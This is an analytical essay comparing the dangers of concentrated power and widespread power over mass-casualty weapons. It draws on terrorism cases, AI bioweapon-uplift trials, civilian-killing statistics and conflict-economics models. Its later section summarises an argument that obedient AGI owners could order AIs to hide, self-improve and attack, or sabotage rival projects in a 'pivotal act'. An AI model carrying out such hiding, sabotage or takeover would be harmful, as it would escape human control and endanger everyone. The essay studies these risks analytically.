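The record is too thin to reliably estimate how often people who could have attempted a mass-casualty attack did so. The count of three groups in roughly half a century (RISE, Al-Qaeda and Aum) includes only well-known cases, and nobody knows how many other groups considered mass killing and gave up because it was too hard.

The figures for individuals are no more certain. Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher, seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, which killed five people. If, for illustration, 10,000 people had comparable skills and access for 25 years and one of them attacked, the rate would be one attack per 250,000 person-years, or four per million people per year. Because this estimate rests on a single event, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 22 per million. That range includes both Righetti's assumed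 rate for biologists with laboratory doctorates, 0.3 per million, and a rate 70 times higher.

### Why the willing have usually been unable

Kallenborn and Ackerman have little doubt that among eight billion people, many with mental illness or severe trauma, a few will come to see killing everyone as the solution to their troubles. They still consider it extremely unlikely that terrorists will end humanity in the near to medium term.

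One reason is that a lone individual would currently find such an attack much harder than a group of at least several people would, and the members of a group usually have to share its aim. People join terrorist groups for many reasons, including family loyalty, romance and thrills, but few of these would lead someone to accept the death of everyone they know. Accepting that takes an ideology, and few ideologies call for it. Kallenborn and Ackerman name three candidates: the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can begin, extreme environmentalism, and a strong form of negative utilitarianism. In 2023 they knew of no non-state group or individual that had explicitly adopted the third. In May 2025 a man who held broadly similar views bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people.

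The need for a team is a safeguard, partly because any recruit might go to the police. But recruits do not have to want mass killing when they join. Aum Shinrikyo's members joined a religion, and some of them later released nerve agent in the Tokyo subway.

The other reason is that the weapons are inadequate. Terrorists could not plausibly get enough nuclear bombs to threaten humanity. They would have to trick governments into using theirs, perhaps by faking a missile warning or staging an attack and blaming a rival state. This would work only if political and military leaders reacted exactly as the terrorists hoped. Kallenborn and Ackerman think biological weapons are the only existing weapons terrorists might make and use themselves that could plausibly threaten everyone, because organisms copy themselves. Natural limits on disease and the public health response would still make this very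 hard. However, Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that biotechnology is steadily reducing the skill required and that AI may lower the barriers considerably.

They see two exceptions that take much less skill. The first is sabotage of defences against some other danger. If an asteroid were about to hit the Earth, a single sympathiser inside NASA could doom everyone by delaying the mission to deflect it. The second is an attack whose worst damage comes from the reaction to it. After a limited biological attack, governments might restrict research so severely that scientists could not respond to the next pandemic. Or a government might remove the safeguards from a superintelligent AI in its hurry to find the attackers.

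An attacker using these routes needs few resources but a lot of luck, because the asteroid has to be coming, or the government has to overreact in the particular way that causes the harm. These routes complicate the counting argument, since the number of people able to do this kind of harm depends on what else is going wrong at the time. Cutting the number of people who can make weapons would not remove the danger that a saboteur poses.

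Kallenborn and Ackerman's scepticism about human extinction is persuasive for 2023, but it does not rule out attacks that kill thousands or millions. Both of their main reasons also depend on technology. If AI systems can do work that once required accomplices, an attacker no longer needs a group whose members agree, and fewer people can inform on the plot.

### Ability and motive

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that individuals and small groups would be able to abuse genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in new ways, because doing so would not require large facilities or rare materials. He called this "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Amodei borrows the phrase and argues that mass killing requires both ability and motive, which may be negatively correlated.

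Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. The disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and patience to do it. Exceptions such as Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, become famous because they are rare. Amodei fears that AI will break this pattern by guiding the loner through the work step by step, as technical support helps someone who knows nothing about computers.

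If the people who gain the ability to attack are more dangerous than those who already have it, the risk will grow faster than the number of people who can attack. Righetti assumes the reverse, that people with more training in biology are more likely to attempt a biological attack.

Suppose 100,000 people can now release a plague, AI raises that number to a million, and one in a million of the newcomers would do it. AI would then add about one attacker on average.

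| How willing the original 100,000 are, compared with the newcomers | Expected number both able and willing before AI | After AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as willing | 0.01 | 0.91 | 91-fold |
| Equally willing | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10-fold |
| Three times as willing | 0.3 | 1.2 | 4-fold |

The increase varies greatly from row to row, but the number of people who would attack after AI is close to one in every row, because the newcomers outnumber the original group nine to one. The correlation between ability and motive therefore matters more for explaining past safety than for predicting future danger. If Amodei is right, there have been few attacks so far because the people able to carry them out were unusually stable, so the record is a poor guide to what a wider group would do.

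It is hard to establish whether Amodei is right that skilled people are less likely to want to attack. Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which looks like evidence against him. Torres cites research that describes the largest group of members of the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement, as well-educated and technologically literate men. Amodei replies that if an attack takes great skill, the people who succeed at it will be skilled even when most people with the motive are not. That is a fair point, but it also means the education of past attackers cannot support his view. He points to school shootings, which take little skill and are committed by people of modest ability. But showing a negative correlation between skill and motive would require comparing how often skilled and unskilled people attempt the same crime when both are able to commit it.

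### How much AI helps would-be attackers

Amodei's argument also requires AI to give unskilled people real ability. He reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested AI models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He also thought models without safeguards were nearing the point where they could guide someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process of producing a biological weapon.

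Computer-based tests support him more clearly than laboratory tests do. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. But a model that can answer an expert's question may still be little use to a novice who doesn't know what to ask. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies, including several from 2024 and 2025 that found no significant benefit from AI, some with only eight or ten participants. The fourfold gain in novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks came from a study of 57 people.

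In the largest laboratory trial, by Hong and colleagues, novices worked for eight weeks on tasks that model part of the process of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. When the researchers pooled results across all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The tasks differed from Anthropic's, but that range includes both a doubling of the chance of success and no effect. Over the course of the trial, participants with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became surer that it would have helped them.

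Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that bad advice was to blame as well as a lack of hands-on skill. At one stage, 56 people with AI appeared to have chosen the right materials on their computers, but only 12 then succeeded in the laboratory. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used a workable combination and method, so the success rate at the laboratory step was as high as 41%, not 21%. The other 27 might have failed anyway, but the AI had often given wrong advice on a problem that required no manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

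Jia and colleagues distinguish basic laboratory skills, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills. The trial provides some support for this, because about one in 15 of the novices without AI completed the core tasks with no teacher, although they had a fully equipped laboratory and the tasks covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. Even so, an obstacle that one motivated beginner in 15 can overcome offers little protection if millions of people might try.

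Attackers also need materials and equipment, which better advice does not provide. Companies that make DNA to order could refuse dangerous requests, but when Amodei wrote, no US federal rule required them to screen orders. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that proper screening should have stopped. He supports mandatory screening but says AI models would still need safeguards.

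For now, the threat may come mainly from people who already have some training, like the scientists in the five cases that Anthropic disclosed. Those cases show that capable people use AI for dangerous work, but not that any of them wanted to kill, since research that could help make a weapon may have an innocent purpose.

More help from AI would probably not raise the risk in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future version of the wet lab trial found that AI gave novices a fivefold boost, an outbreak caused by people would be only twice as likely. This makes sense if a lack of skill is only one of several things that prevent such outbreaks.

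### Whether attackers would choose mass killing

Few violent people may want to kill with biological weapons, which Amodei calls the best objection to his argument. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people and does not fit the military fantasies that many killers have. Even with AI, it might also take months of work, and most disturbed people may not have the patience for that. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as the means become widely available.

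Still, Amodei considers this "very flimsy protection". The September 11 hijackers put much time and effort into their plan, and a determined ideological group could put as much into a biological attack. The kinds of murder people commit also change. Serial killers were common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the following two decades. Amodei attributes the shift to killers copying one another, since no new technology explains it. Torres expects environmental damage to produce more ecoterrorists and apocalyptic movements in the coming decades.

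If motives spread by imitation, the chance that any one person who can attack will do so could stay close to zero for years after many people gain the ability, then rise sharply once somebody has shown how many people one attacker can kill. A few years without an attack would then be weak evidence that the wider public can safely hold such power.

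## Whether the powerful few are more dangerous than other people

Ten holders of power are as dangerous as a million only if each of the ten is 100,000 times as likely to attack as each of the million. This requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because if the million attack at Righetti's rate for people without a science degree, 1 in 100 million per year, each of the ten would need a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking each year.

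Governments with nuclear weapons may be about that dangerous. The nine of them have held such weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years, and in one of those years, 1945, the United States destroyed two cities. One year of use in 500 is 200,000 times the rate that Righetti assumes for ordinary people. But one event is too few to estimate a rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 20,000 per year to 1 in 90. The ratio also depends on who the other holders would be. For skilled biologists, the 2001 anthrax attacks suggest a rate of very roughly four attacks a year per million people, and the governments' rate is only 500 times that.

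So the powerful few might be dangerous enough to cancel out the safety gained from there being fewer of them, though these figures are far too rough to show that they are. Four things could make them more dangerous than other people: stronger incentives to strike, a path to power that favours ruthless people, victims who cannot hit back, and organisations that carry out their orders.

### Incentives to strike

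Only someone with very unusual values would blow up a city knowing they would suffer greatly for it, but a president might do it simply because they want their own country to survive. Bostrom calls this kind of danger a *Type-2a vulnerability*, a level of technology at which powerful actors can devastate civilization and, in a world as loosely governed as ours, have incentives to do so. His main example is a "safe first strike", in which whoever attacks first suffers little in return.

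The Cold War shows how much the incentives to attack can change. American war planners were much more inclined towards a pre-emptive nuclear strike in a crisis before both superpowers had second-strike capability, which submarine-launched missiles did much to secure. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track, one nuclear explosion disables other warheads over a wide area, and nobody can reliably detect a missile launch. The side that struck first would come through relatively unscathed, or would at least expect to, since war planners at the time largely ignored the possibility of a nuclear winter. Leaders in this world would be much more likely to attack even if they were no crueller than the real ones.

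Fear has been the main reason to consider a first strike, but leaders could also strike for gain. Some scholars of international relations believe that conquest is much less profitable than it was before the post-industrial era, and that this has helped to keep the peace. Bostrom suggests that a new manufacturing or energy technology could make physical resources more valuable, and conquest attractive again.

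Leaders might also risk everyone's lives. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, but calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1% chance of killing everyone and settling the question would have taken ten more years of study. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, might have tested the bomb anyway because they feared that Nazi Germany would get one first. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the test's expected death toll would have been 23 million.

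However, anyone in the same position would have the same incentives. If a million people could each destroy the others by striking first, they would have as much reason to fear one another as ten governments do. Incentives make the few more dangerous per person only if ordinary people would lack them. Ordinary people would lack some of them, since a government can win territory or remove a rival army, whereas someone who releases a plague does not conquer anything.

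### Ruthless people in power

People who reach the top may also have worse characters than the people they rule. Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that malevolent people often rise to power. They define malevolent people as those who score very high on at least some of the four "Dark Tetrad" traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Their main examples are Hitler, Mao and Stalin. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch.

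Althaus and Baumann think people with malevolent traits may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders. People with these traits are often obsessed with power, and the traits may help them get it. The autocratic leaders with the worst characters also seem to have presided over the most harm.

Althaus and Baumann discuss several obvious problems with the evidence for this. Historians and journalists may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Political instability or extremist ideology could explain the atrocities better than anyone's personality. On the other hand, some people, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain, gained power in autocratic systems and used it relatively well, which suggests that character makes some difference. One study they cite found that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely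 to use military force. They call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen risks such as international conflict "fairly weak".

Even if power tends to go to people of worse character, this can raise the risk per holder only so much. Suppose that 1% of people are psychopaths and that only psychopaths would ever commit mass murder. If every holder were a psychopath, the risk per holder would be at most 100 times what it would be for holders chosen at random. For selection alone to raise the risk by a factor of 100,000, every holder would have to belong to a type found in only one person in 100,000. One holder in ten would be enough if the type were found in only one person in a million and nobody else would ever attack.

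Hitler or Stalin could have been a one-in-a-million character. But a political system would have to promote such people very reliably to fill one in ten of the top positions with them, and people of other types commit mass murder too. Selection is therefore unlikely to close the gap by itself, but it might when combined with strong incentives. If selection makes leaders 100 times as willing as other people to kill, incentives need to increase that willingness only by another factor of 1,000.

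Selection for ruthlessness probably raises the chance of millions of deaths more than it raises the chance of extinction. Dictators generally want subjects, and none of the three dictators in the main examples tried to kill everyone. Althaus and Baumann still think malevolent leaders increase the risk of extinction, because they are more willing to take extreme risks and make threats, which makes conflicts involving them more likely to escalate.

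### Victims who cannot hit back

In 1945 the United States had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation, because Japan had no atomic bomb. Governments that attack their own people often face even less risk. Early in 2026, Iranian government forces killed at least 5,200 people during widespread protests, according to The New Republic's *A Truth From Iran to Minneapolis*.

The commenter on *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* who credited firearms with bringing about democracy thinks impunity is the central problem. In the commenter's view, powerful people have altruistic urges, but their urge to dominate others is often stronger. The masses are protected by their "threat-value", the harm they could do to the people above them. Their economic usefulness doesn't protect them, because slaves are useful too. The commenter doubts that any small group could defeat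 the strongest armies, but thinks it is good that small groups can hurt them.

As a partial answer, the post predicts that very advanced AI will create so much wealth that the powerful could give everyone a comfortable life at little cost to themselves. A few altruists among them would then be enough. If other members of the elite planned to get rid of the public, an altruist with sufficiently destructive weapons could threaten to retaliate, so the public would not need weapons of its own.

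This is a lot to ask of the altruists. They must be willing to start a catastrophe for the sake of strangers, and their rivals must believe they would. They must also have reached the top of a system that may favour ruthless people. If they lose interest, the public cannot replace them.

A better answer is that people can threaten their rulers without being able to kill thousands of others. A rifle can kill a tyrant, and mass strikes and desertions can bring down a government. A plague is a poor weapon against rulers, who are likely to have the best doctors and shelters. If the commenter is right about threat-value, that is a good reason to want people to be able to resist their government, but a much weaker reason to want a million of them to be able to carry out a mass-casualty attack.

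Being able to fight back doesn't always save lives, either. Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024) puts deaths in armed conflict between 1989 and 2025 at 4.2 million, excluding deaths from disease and starvation. About 1.3 million people died in one-sided attacks on civilians. Nearly all the others died in fighting between armed opponents, including 2.1 million in conflicts between a government and a rebel group. These totals include soldiers as well as civilians, and nobody can count the massacres that didn't happen because the intended victims were armed. But so many people die in fighting between armed opponents that we can't assume armed resistance makes people safer on balance.

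### Organisations that obey

A lone attacker who needs help has to find people willing to take part in mass murder. A head of government already has thousands of subordinates, who can carry out an order without sharing the motive behind it. The American president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike and does not need the consent of the four key advisers (FJehn, 2026, *Who shapes global risk?*).

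Organisations also make it more likely that an attack will succeed. FJehn describes a model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson in which a biological attacker has to complete a series of steps, such as having the idea, testing it, evading capture and scaling it up. Each step is harder for people with fewer resources. Weak attackers are more numerous, but in the model the few powerful ones are more likely to complete every step.

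A made-up example shows why. Suppose an attack has five steps. If a government has a 90% chance of completing each one, it succeeds 59% of the time. If a lone attacker has a 10% chance at each step, only one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. It would take about 59,000 lone attempts to produce as many successes, on average, as one government attempt. But if new technology raised the lone attacker's chance at each step to 50%, about 3% of attempts would succeed, more than 3,000 times as many as before. Sandberg and Nelson acknowledge that their result could change if the steps become much easier.

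The history of biological weapons fits this model. At its height, the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, far more than Aum Shinrikyo could have. As far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union never used these weapons in a mass-casualty attack, so a large organisation with the means to attack does not always do so. The Japanese army did use biological weapons in China in the 1930s and 1940s, against people who could not retaliate with similar weapons. Estimates of the number it killed range from thousands to hundreds of thousands.

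Luke Kemp, a University of Cambridge scholar, calls the powerful organisations he blames for most global catastrophic risk "agents of doom." Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) quotes his view that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power." In the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he names the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry, and denies that human nature is to blame. FJehn, summarising an earlier article by Kemp, points out that nobody can build a nuclear weapon in their backyard. The United States and Russia own almost 90% of the world's nuclear weapons.

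Kemp's argument is convincing about where most of the danger comes from today, but it is less useful for comparing a world of few holders with a world of many. Climate change isn't an attack, since oil companies sell fuel to make money, not to kill anyone. And the few may produce nearly all of today's danger because nobody else can. Someone who favours non-proliferation could agree with Kemp and still think that a million more people with the same weapons would make things worse.

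In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) tries to combine Kemp's approach with the study of people who want to destroy the world. Torres sorts such people by four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting a global or apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Torres then asks who would have been most responsible if a global catastrophe had already happened, which points towards Kemp's organisations, and concludes that humanity has to deal with both dangers.

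Kemp is mainly concerned with organisations that can do enormous harm but don't usually want to, while most of the people in Torres's earlier work wanted to do such harm but lacked the means. The worst case is someone who wants mass death and commands an organisation that can cause it. That can happen if a malevolent person takes over a government, or if technology gives a small group the means that only governments have now. Concentrating power makes it harder for small groups to get those means, but does nothing to stop a malevolent person from taking over a government.

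### The record of mass killing

The main modern data on the killing of civilians come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). It defines one-sided violence as the use of armed force against civilians, by a government or a formally organised group, that kills at least 25 people in a year. This excludes civilians who die in crossfire and people whom governments kill in custody (Pettersson 2026, *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook*).

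Governments and other groups have killed about 1.3 million civilians since 1989, and published summaries of the data give rough limits on how many each killed. About 800,000 people died in Rwanda, nearly all in the 1994 genocide, and the data attribute most of the genocide deaths to the government. *Trends in One-sided Violence by Non-state Actors* (Eck and Hultman, 2016) reports that non-state groups killed an average of 6,598 civilians a year from 1989 to 2014, which comes to about 172,000 in all. For 2025, *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) counts almost 76,500 deaths, of which governments caused almost 5,900, leaving about 70,600 for non-state groups.

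| Civilians killed in one-sided violence, 1989–2025 | Including Rwanda | Excluding Rwanda |
|---|---|---|
| Total | about 1.3 million | about 500,000 |
| By non-state groups | at least 240,000 | at least 240,000 |
| By governments | at most 1.06 million | at most 260,000 |

The minimum for non-state groups includes no killings from 2015 to 2024. Rustad reports that one-sided violence killed 14,200 people in 2024 alone, and non-state groups did most of the killing. Governments have therefore killed most of the victims since 1989 if the Rwandan genocide, which lasted about 100 days, is included, but probably a minority if it is not.

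The 2025 figure is the highest since 1994. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) attributes this mainly to the massacre of civilians in the Sudanese city of El Fasher after a paramilitary force captured it. Governments also killed civilians that year. Rustad points to violence after Tanzania's election, and Therese Pettersson, who leads the UCDP project, mentioned Syria's government in an interview on Arizona Public Radio (2026).

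The label "non-state" is misleading in this debate because the worst of these groups were armies. The ADFL, a rebel alliance, killed 30,110 civilians in 1996, the year before it took over the government of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The self-declared Serbian republic in Bosnia and its allies killed 8,360 in 1995. Like governments, such groups have commanders, fighters who obey them and unarmed victims. UCDP counts only governments and groups that have announced a name, which excludes lone attackers, so the figures mostly compare one kind of concentrated power with another.

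The data also probably understate killings by governments. Eck and Hultman point out that repressive governments can censor or intimidate the journalists whose reports supply much of the data. UCDP also generally uses the lower number when sources disagree and none is clearly more reliable.

The worst state killing of the twentieth century happened before 1989. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. He later raised his total for the whole century to 262 million, mainly by adding more deaths from colonial rule and from the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward. Many historians think Rummel's figures are much too high. He attributed about 62 million deaths to the Soviet Union, while estimates based on Soviet archives are mostly below 20 million. People also disagree about whether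 to count the famine, since Mao's policies caused it but may not have been meant to kill. Even estimates far below Rummel's put the total in the tens of millions, far more than any individual or terrorist group has killed.

### What the record cannot show

These totals don't show what other people would do with the same power, since governments killed more partly because they had armies, prisons, railways and control over food. Comparing how often governments and individuals kill doesn't show this either, because nobody knows how many individuals had the means to kill on a large scale.

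Fourteen governments, about 7% of the world's total, each killed at least 25 civilians in one-sided violence in 2024, according to the previous edition of *Conflict Trends*. Suppose, generously, that ten lone attackers also killed 25 or more people that year. That is one in 800 million people, so the average government would be more than 50 million times as likely as the average person to kill on that scale, far above the break-even ratio of 100,000.

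However, many of the eight billion are children, or too ill to attack anyone, or have no access to a weapon that could kill so many. If only one person in 1,000 had the means, the ratio would fall to about 57,000, below break-even. The comparison also counts a government as one holder, although thousands of people may be able to start a massacre in its name. And a mass-casualty attack kills far more than 25 people, so a government that kills 25 may never carry one out.

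The best evidence would be cases where people with little power suddenly gained a lot. Rebel groups that grow into armies come closest, and some have killed on the scale of governments. This suggests that the danger comes from commanding an armed force among people who can't resist, whether or not the commander runs a state. But the evidence is limited because rebel leaders, like presidents, aren't a random sample of humanity. If a million ordinary people each gained a weapon, a far smaller share of them would be warlords, and most would have no war to fight.

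### Whether oppression creates attackers

Concentrated power might also increase the number of people who want to destroy the world. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that this group, the "apocalyptic residual", is not fixed and that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of it. If so, the surveillance that Bostrom considers as a remedy could make more people dangerous, which would give governments a reason to watch people even more closely.

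Ćirković names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, a young Chinese astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. Years later, she has come to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković uses the novel as a scenario for thinking about risk, and also cites scholars who have noted a morbid streak in totalitarian movements. But a novel can't show how often this happens, and in the same book an American billionaire joins Ye's cause out of radical environmentalism.

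Real cases give only limited support to the idea that repression produces attackers. Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan, while RISE, Theodore Kaczynski and the Palm Springs bomber were all American. Al-Qaeda fits better, since many of its leaders came from Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Repressive states may also produce would-be attackers whom nobody hears about, because the police catch them early or keep the cases secret. FJehn cites research on British elections that found extremism may grow when people feel threatened, and growing authoritarianism can be one such threat.

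If the effect is real, its importance depends on whether the few can keep other people from getting their weapons. Suppose that oppression doubles Bostrom's guess for the residual, from 8,000 people to 16,000. If none of them can get a weapon, the risk of an attack stays the same. If one in 1,000 can, the expected number of armed attackers rises from eight to 16. Oppression is therefore most dangerous where a government makes enemies but is too weak to keep weapons away from them.

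### What AI experts expect

There is little direct evidence on which danger people who study AI consider greater. The closest is a survey of 272 experts that Saeri, Graham and colleagues conducted in late 2025 and reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

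| Risk | If current practices continue (95% interval) | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |

These estimates don't show that the experts worry slightly more about many people with dangerous technology than about a few people with too much power. The intervals overlap too much, and the categories don't match the question. "Dangerous capabilities" includes unintended harm from AI systems. "Power centralization" includes growing inequality and an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and it could count as catastrophic without killing anyone, because the definition also covers outcomes such as a permanent authoritarian regime. "Weapons and cyberattacks" is closer to mass killing, but it doesn't distinguish between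 a government that uses AI to build a weapon and a lone attacker who does the same.

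## Who gets a decisive weapon first

The race argument for concentrating power assumes that a decisive weapon is possible. If it is, people's safety depends mostly on who gets it first. Conflict economists have a formula for how decisive a weapon is, which shows when having many rivals protects people from the strongest one.

### How decisive a weapon is

A *contest success function* gives each side's chance of winning, based on how much effort each side puts in. Effort can mean soldiers, money or computing power. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, describes the usual version, which comes from Gordon Tullock's work on people who compete for favours and privileges. If one side's effort is *A* and the other's is *B*,

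chance that the first side wins = *A*^*m* / (*A*^*m* + *B*^*m*)

The exponent *m* measures decisiveness, meaning how much an advantage in effort raises a side's chance of winning. If one side puts in 60 units of effort and the other 40, the stronger side wins 55% of the time when *m* is 0.5, 60% when *m* is 1, about 84% when *m* is 4 and about 98% when *m* is 10. In the limit, as *m* grows, the stronger side always wins, which Hirshleifer notes is what the standard Lanchester equations of military combat assume.

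Only the ratio of the efforts matters, so 600 against 400 gives the same odds as 60 against 40. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with an exponent above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with an exponent below 1 "poor-rewarding".

With more than two contenders, each one's chance of winning is its effort raised to the power *m*, divided by the sum of everyone's efforts raised to the power *m*. Suppose one contender puts in twice as much effort as each of the others. Against nine rivals, it has an even chance of beating them all if *m* is about 3.2. Against 999,999 rivals, *m* would have to be about 20. A world of a million holders is therefore much harder for one slightly stronger holder to conquer than a world of ten, unless the weapon is extremely decisive.

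The nine rivals in this example all fight separately. If they joined forces, they would put in 9 units of effort against the leader's 2, and with *m* at 3.2 the leader's chance would drop from 50% to less than 1%. High decisiveness favours the larger side, which can be an alliance of weaker holders.

But an alliance needs time to form, and a surprise attack may not leave any. In Tullock's formula, a side that puts in no effort is certain to lose to one that puts in any. A weapon that strikes before anyone can react reduces everyone else's effort to zero, so it can be decisive even if *m* is low. People who make the race argument have this case in mind, and in it the number of rivals doesn't matter.

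### Whether equals can live in peace

Under Tullock's formula, two equal sides can never settle into complete disarmament. In Hirshleifer's example, neither side spends anything on fighting and each gets half of a prize worth 100. If one side then spends 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 100%, and it can expect to gain 99 instead of 50. Both sides can see this, so neither can safely stay unarmed.

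Hirshleifer offers another formula, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio, so a small effort gives only a small advantage. In one of his examples, two sides compete for a prize worth 100. A side that spends 40 on weapons against an unarmed opponent raises its chance of winning to 83%, but its expected gain after that spending is only 43, less than the 50 it could expect if neither side armed. Disarmament can therefore last, because neither side gains by arming in this way.

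He suggests that the ratio formula suits an open battlefield where everyone has full information and weapons never lose their effectiveness. The difference formula suits a world where the losers have refuges, information is poor and the winners get tired. A decisive weapon would remove the refuges and so bring the world closer to the conditions of the ratio formula, which would make peace harder to keep as well as making war worse.

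In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asked when several independent powers can continue to coexist with no authority above them. He called this anarchy, meaning order without a ruler, not chaos. His 2009 chapter of the same title gives examples that include struggles between nations, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and male elephant seals fighting over females. Each party divides its effort between producing things and fighting to take or keep them.

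Such an order lasts only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting brings strongly diminishing returns, and if everyone's income stays above what they need to survive. Otherwise it collapses into either a hierarchy or a scramble in which nobody holds on to anything. If a hierarchy forms, power that was spread equally becomes concentrated without anyone having planned it.

This result depends on treating each group as a single actor. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) instead models groups whose members would each rather leave the fighting to someone else. The order breaks down abruptly at some level of decisiveness above one in Hirshleifer's model, but in Hausken's it survives well beyond that level while gradually becoming easier to upset. Hausken also found that fewer groups can survive as decisiveness rises, and that groups of equal size are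 easier to destabilize than unequal ones.

That last result is a problem for the view that equality alone will keep the peace. But the models describe fights over resources, in which the losers survive and the winners want something to own. They support the claim that more decisive weapons leave fewer independent powers, but they don't estimate how many people would die as that number fell.

### An argument that obedient AI leads to disaster

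Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher, extends the argument about decisive weapons to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people can. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd (2024) argues that solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, could still end in catastrophe, because an AI that obeys its owner will also obey a bad owner.

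Herd expects developers to build AI that follows orders before they build AI with good values of its own. The first kind looks technically easier to build, and the people in charge of AI projects like power and prefer their own values to an average of everyone's.

The first owner of such an AI could try to stop anyone else from getting one, which people in AI safety call a *pivotal act*. If AI improves fairly slowly, Herd thinks the first AGI will be too weak to do this cleanly and would have to sabotage rival projects through their software, then monitor the whole world for new ones. The attempt might fail or lead to a nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try.

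If nobody stops the spread of AIs that can improve themselves, more and more people will control one. Any of these people could order their AI to hide, build its own factories, become more intelligent and develop new ways to attack. Since each improvement helps the AI make the next one, whoever starts first and holds nothing back will probably win.

Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with only one round and a constantly growing number of players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but all of them do better if nobody attacks than if everyone does. Because there is only one round, nobody can punish an attacker later.

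The comparison fits owners who would rather rule the world than share it in peace. Most people would presumably prefer peace, and would have a reason to attack only if they expected someone else to. Suppose an owner values lasting peace at 100, winning a war at 80 and losing one at 0, and would certainly win by attacking now. This owner should wait as long as the chance of somebody else attacking is below 20%. If each of the others has a 1% chance of attacking, waiting is better only if there are at most 22 others.

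Ten owners like this could leave one another alone, while a hundred would each have a reason to strike. This partly explains why ten should be safer than a million, which the race argument alone doesn't. Even 22 may be too many, since each owner knows the others are doing the same calculation. The numbers are invented, however, and an owner who is unsure of winning should wait longer.

Herd thinks the world might survive for a time with a handful of superintelligent AIs controlled by a few governments. He points out that it has survived a nuclear standoff, but with only nine participants. He also considers a coalition of owners who agree to watch everyone, and hopes the first people to talk to a superhuman AI will see the danger and declare a worldwide moratorium.

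### Whether attackers can choose their weapon

The weakest claim in this argument is that the first to attack probably wins. Herd supports it by saying that explosions are easier to set off by surprise than to stop. That is true of explosions, but an attacker also has to find all the enemy's weapons and people, and a single missed submarine might be enough to retaliate. Some of Herd's readers think biology gives the attacker this much advantage but doubt that other technologies do.

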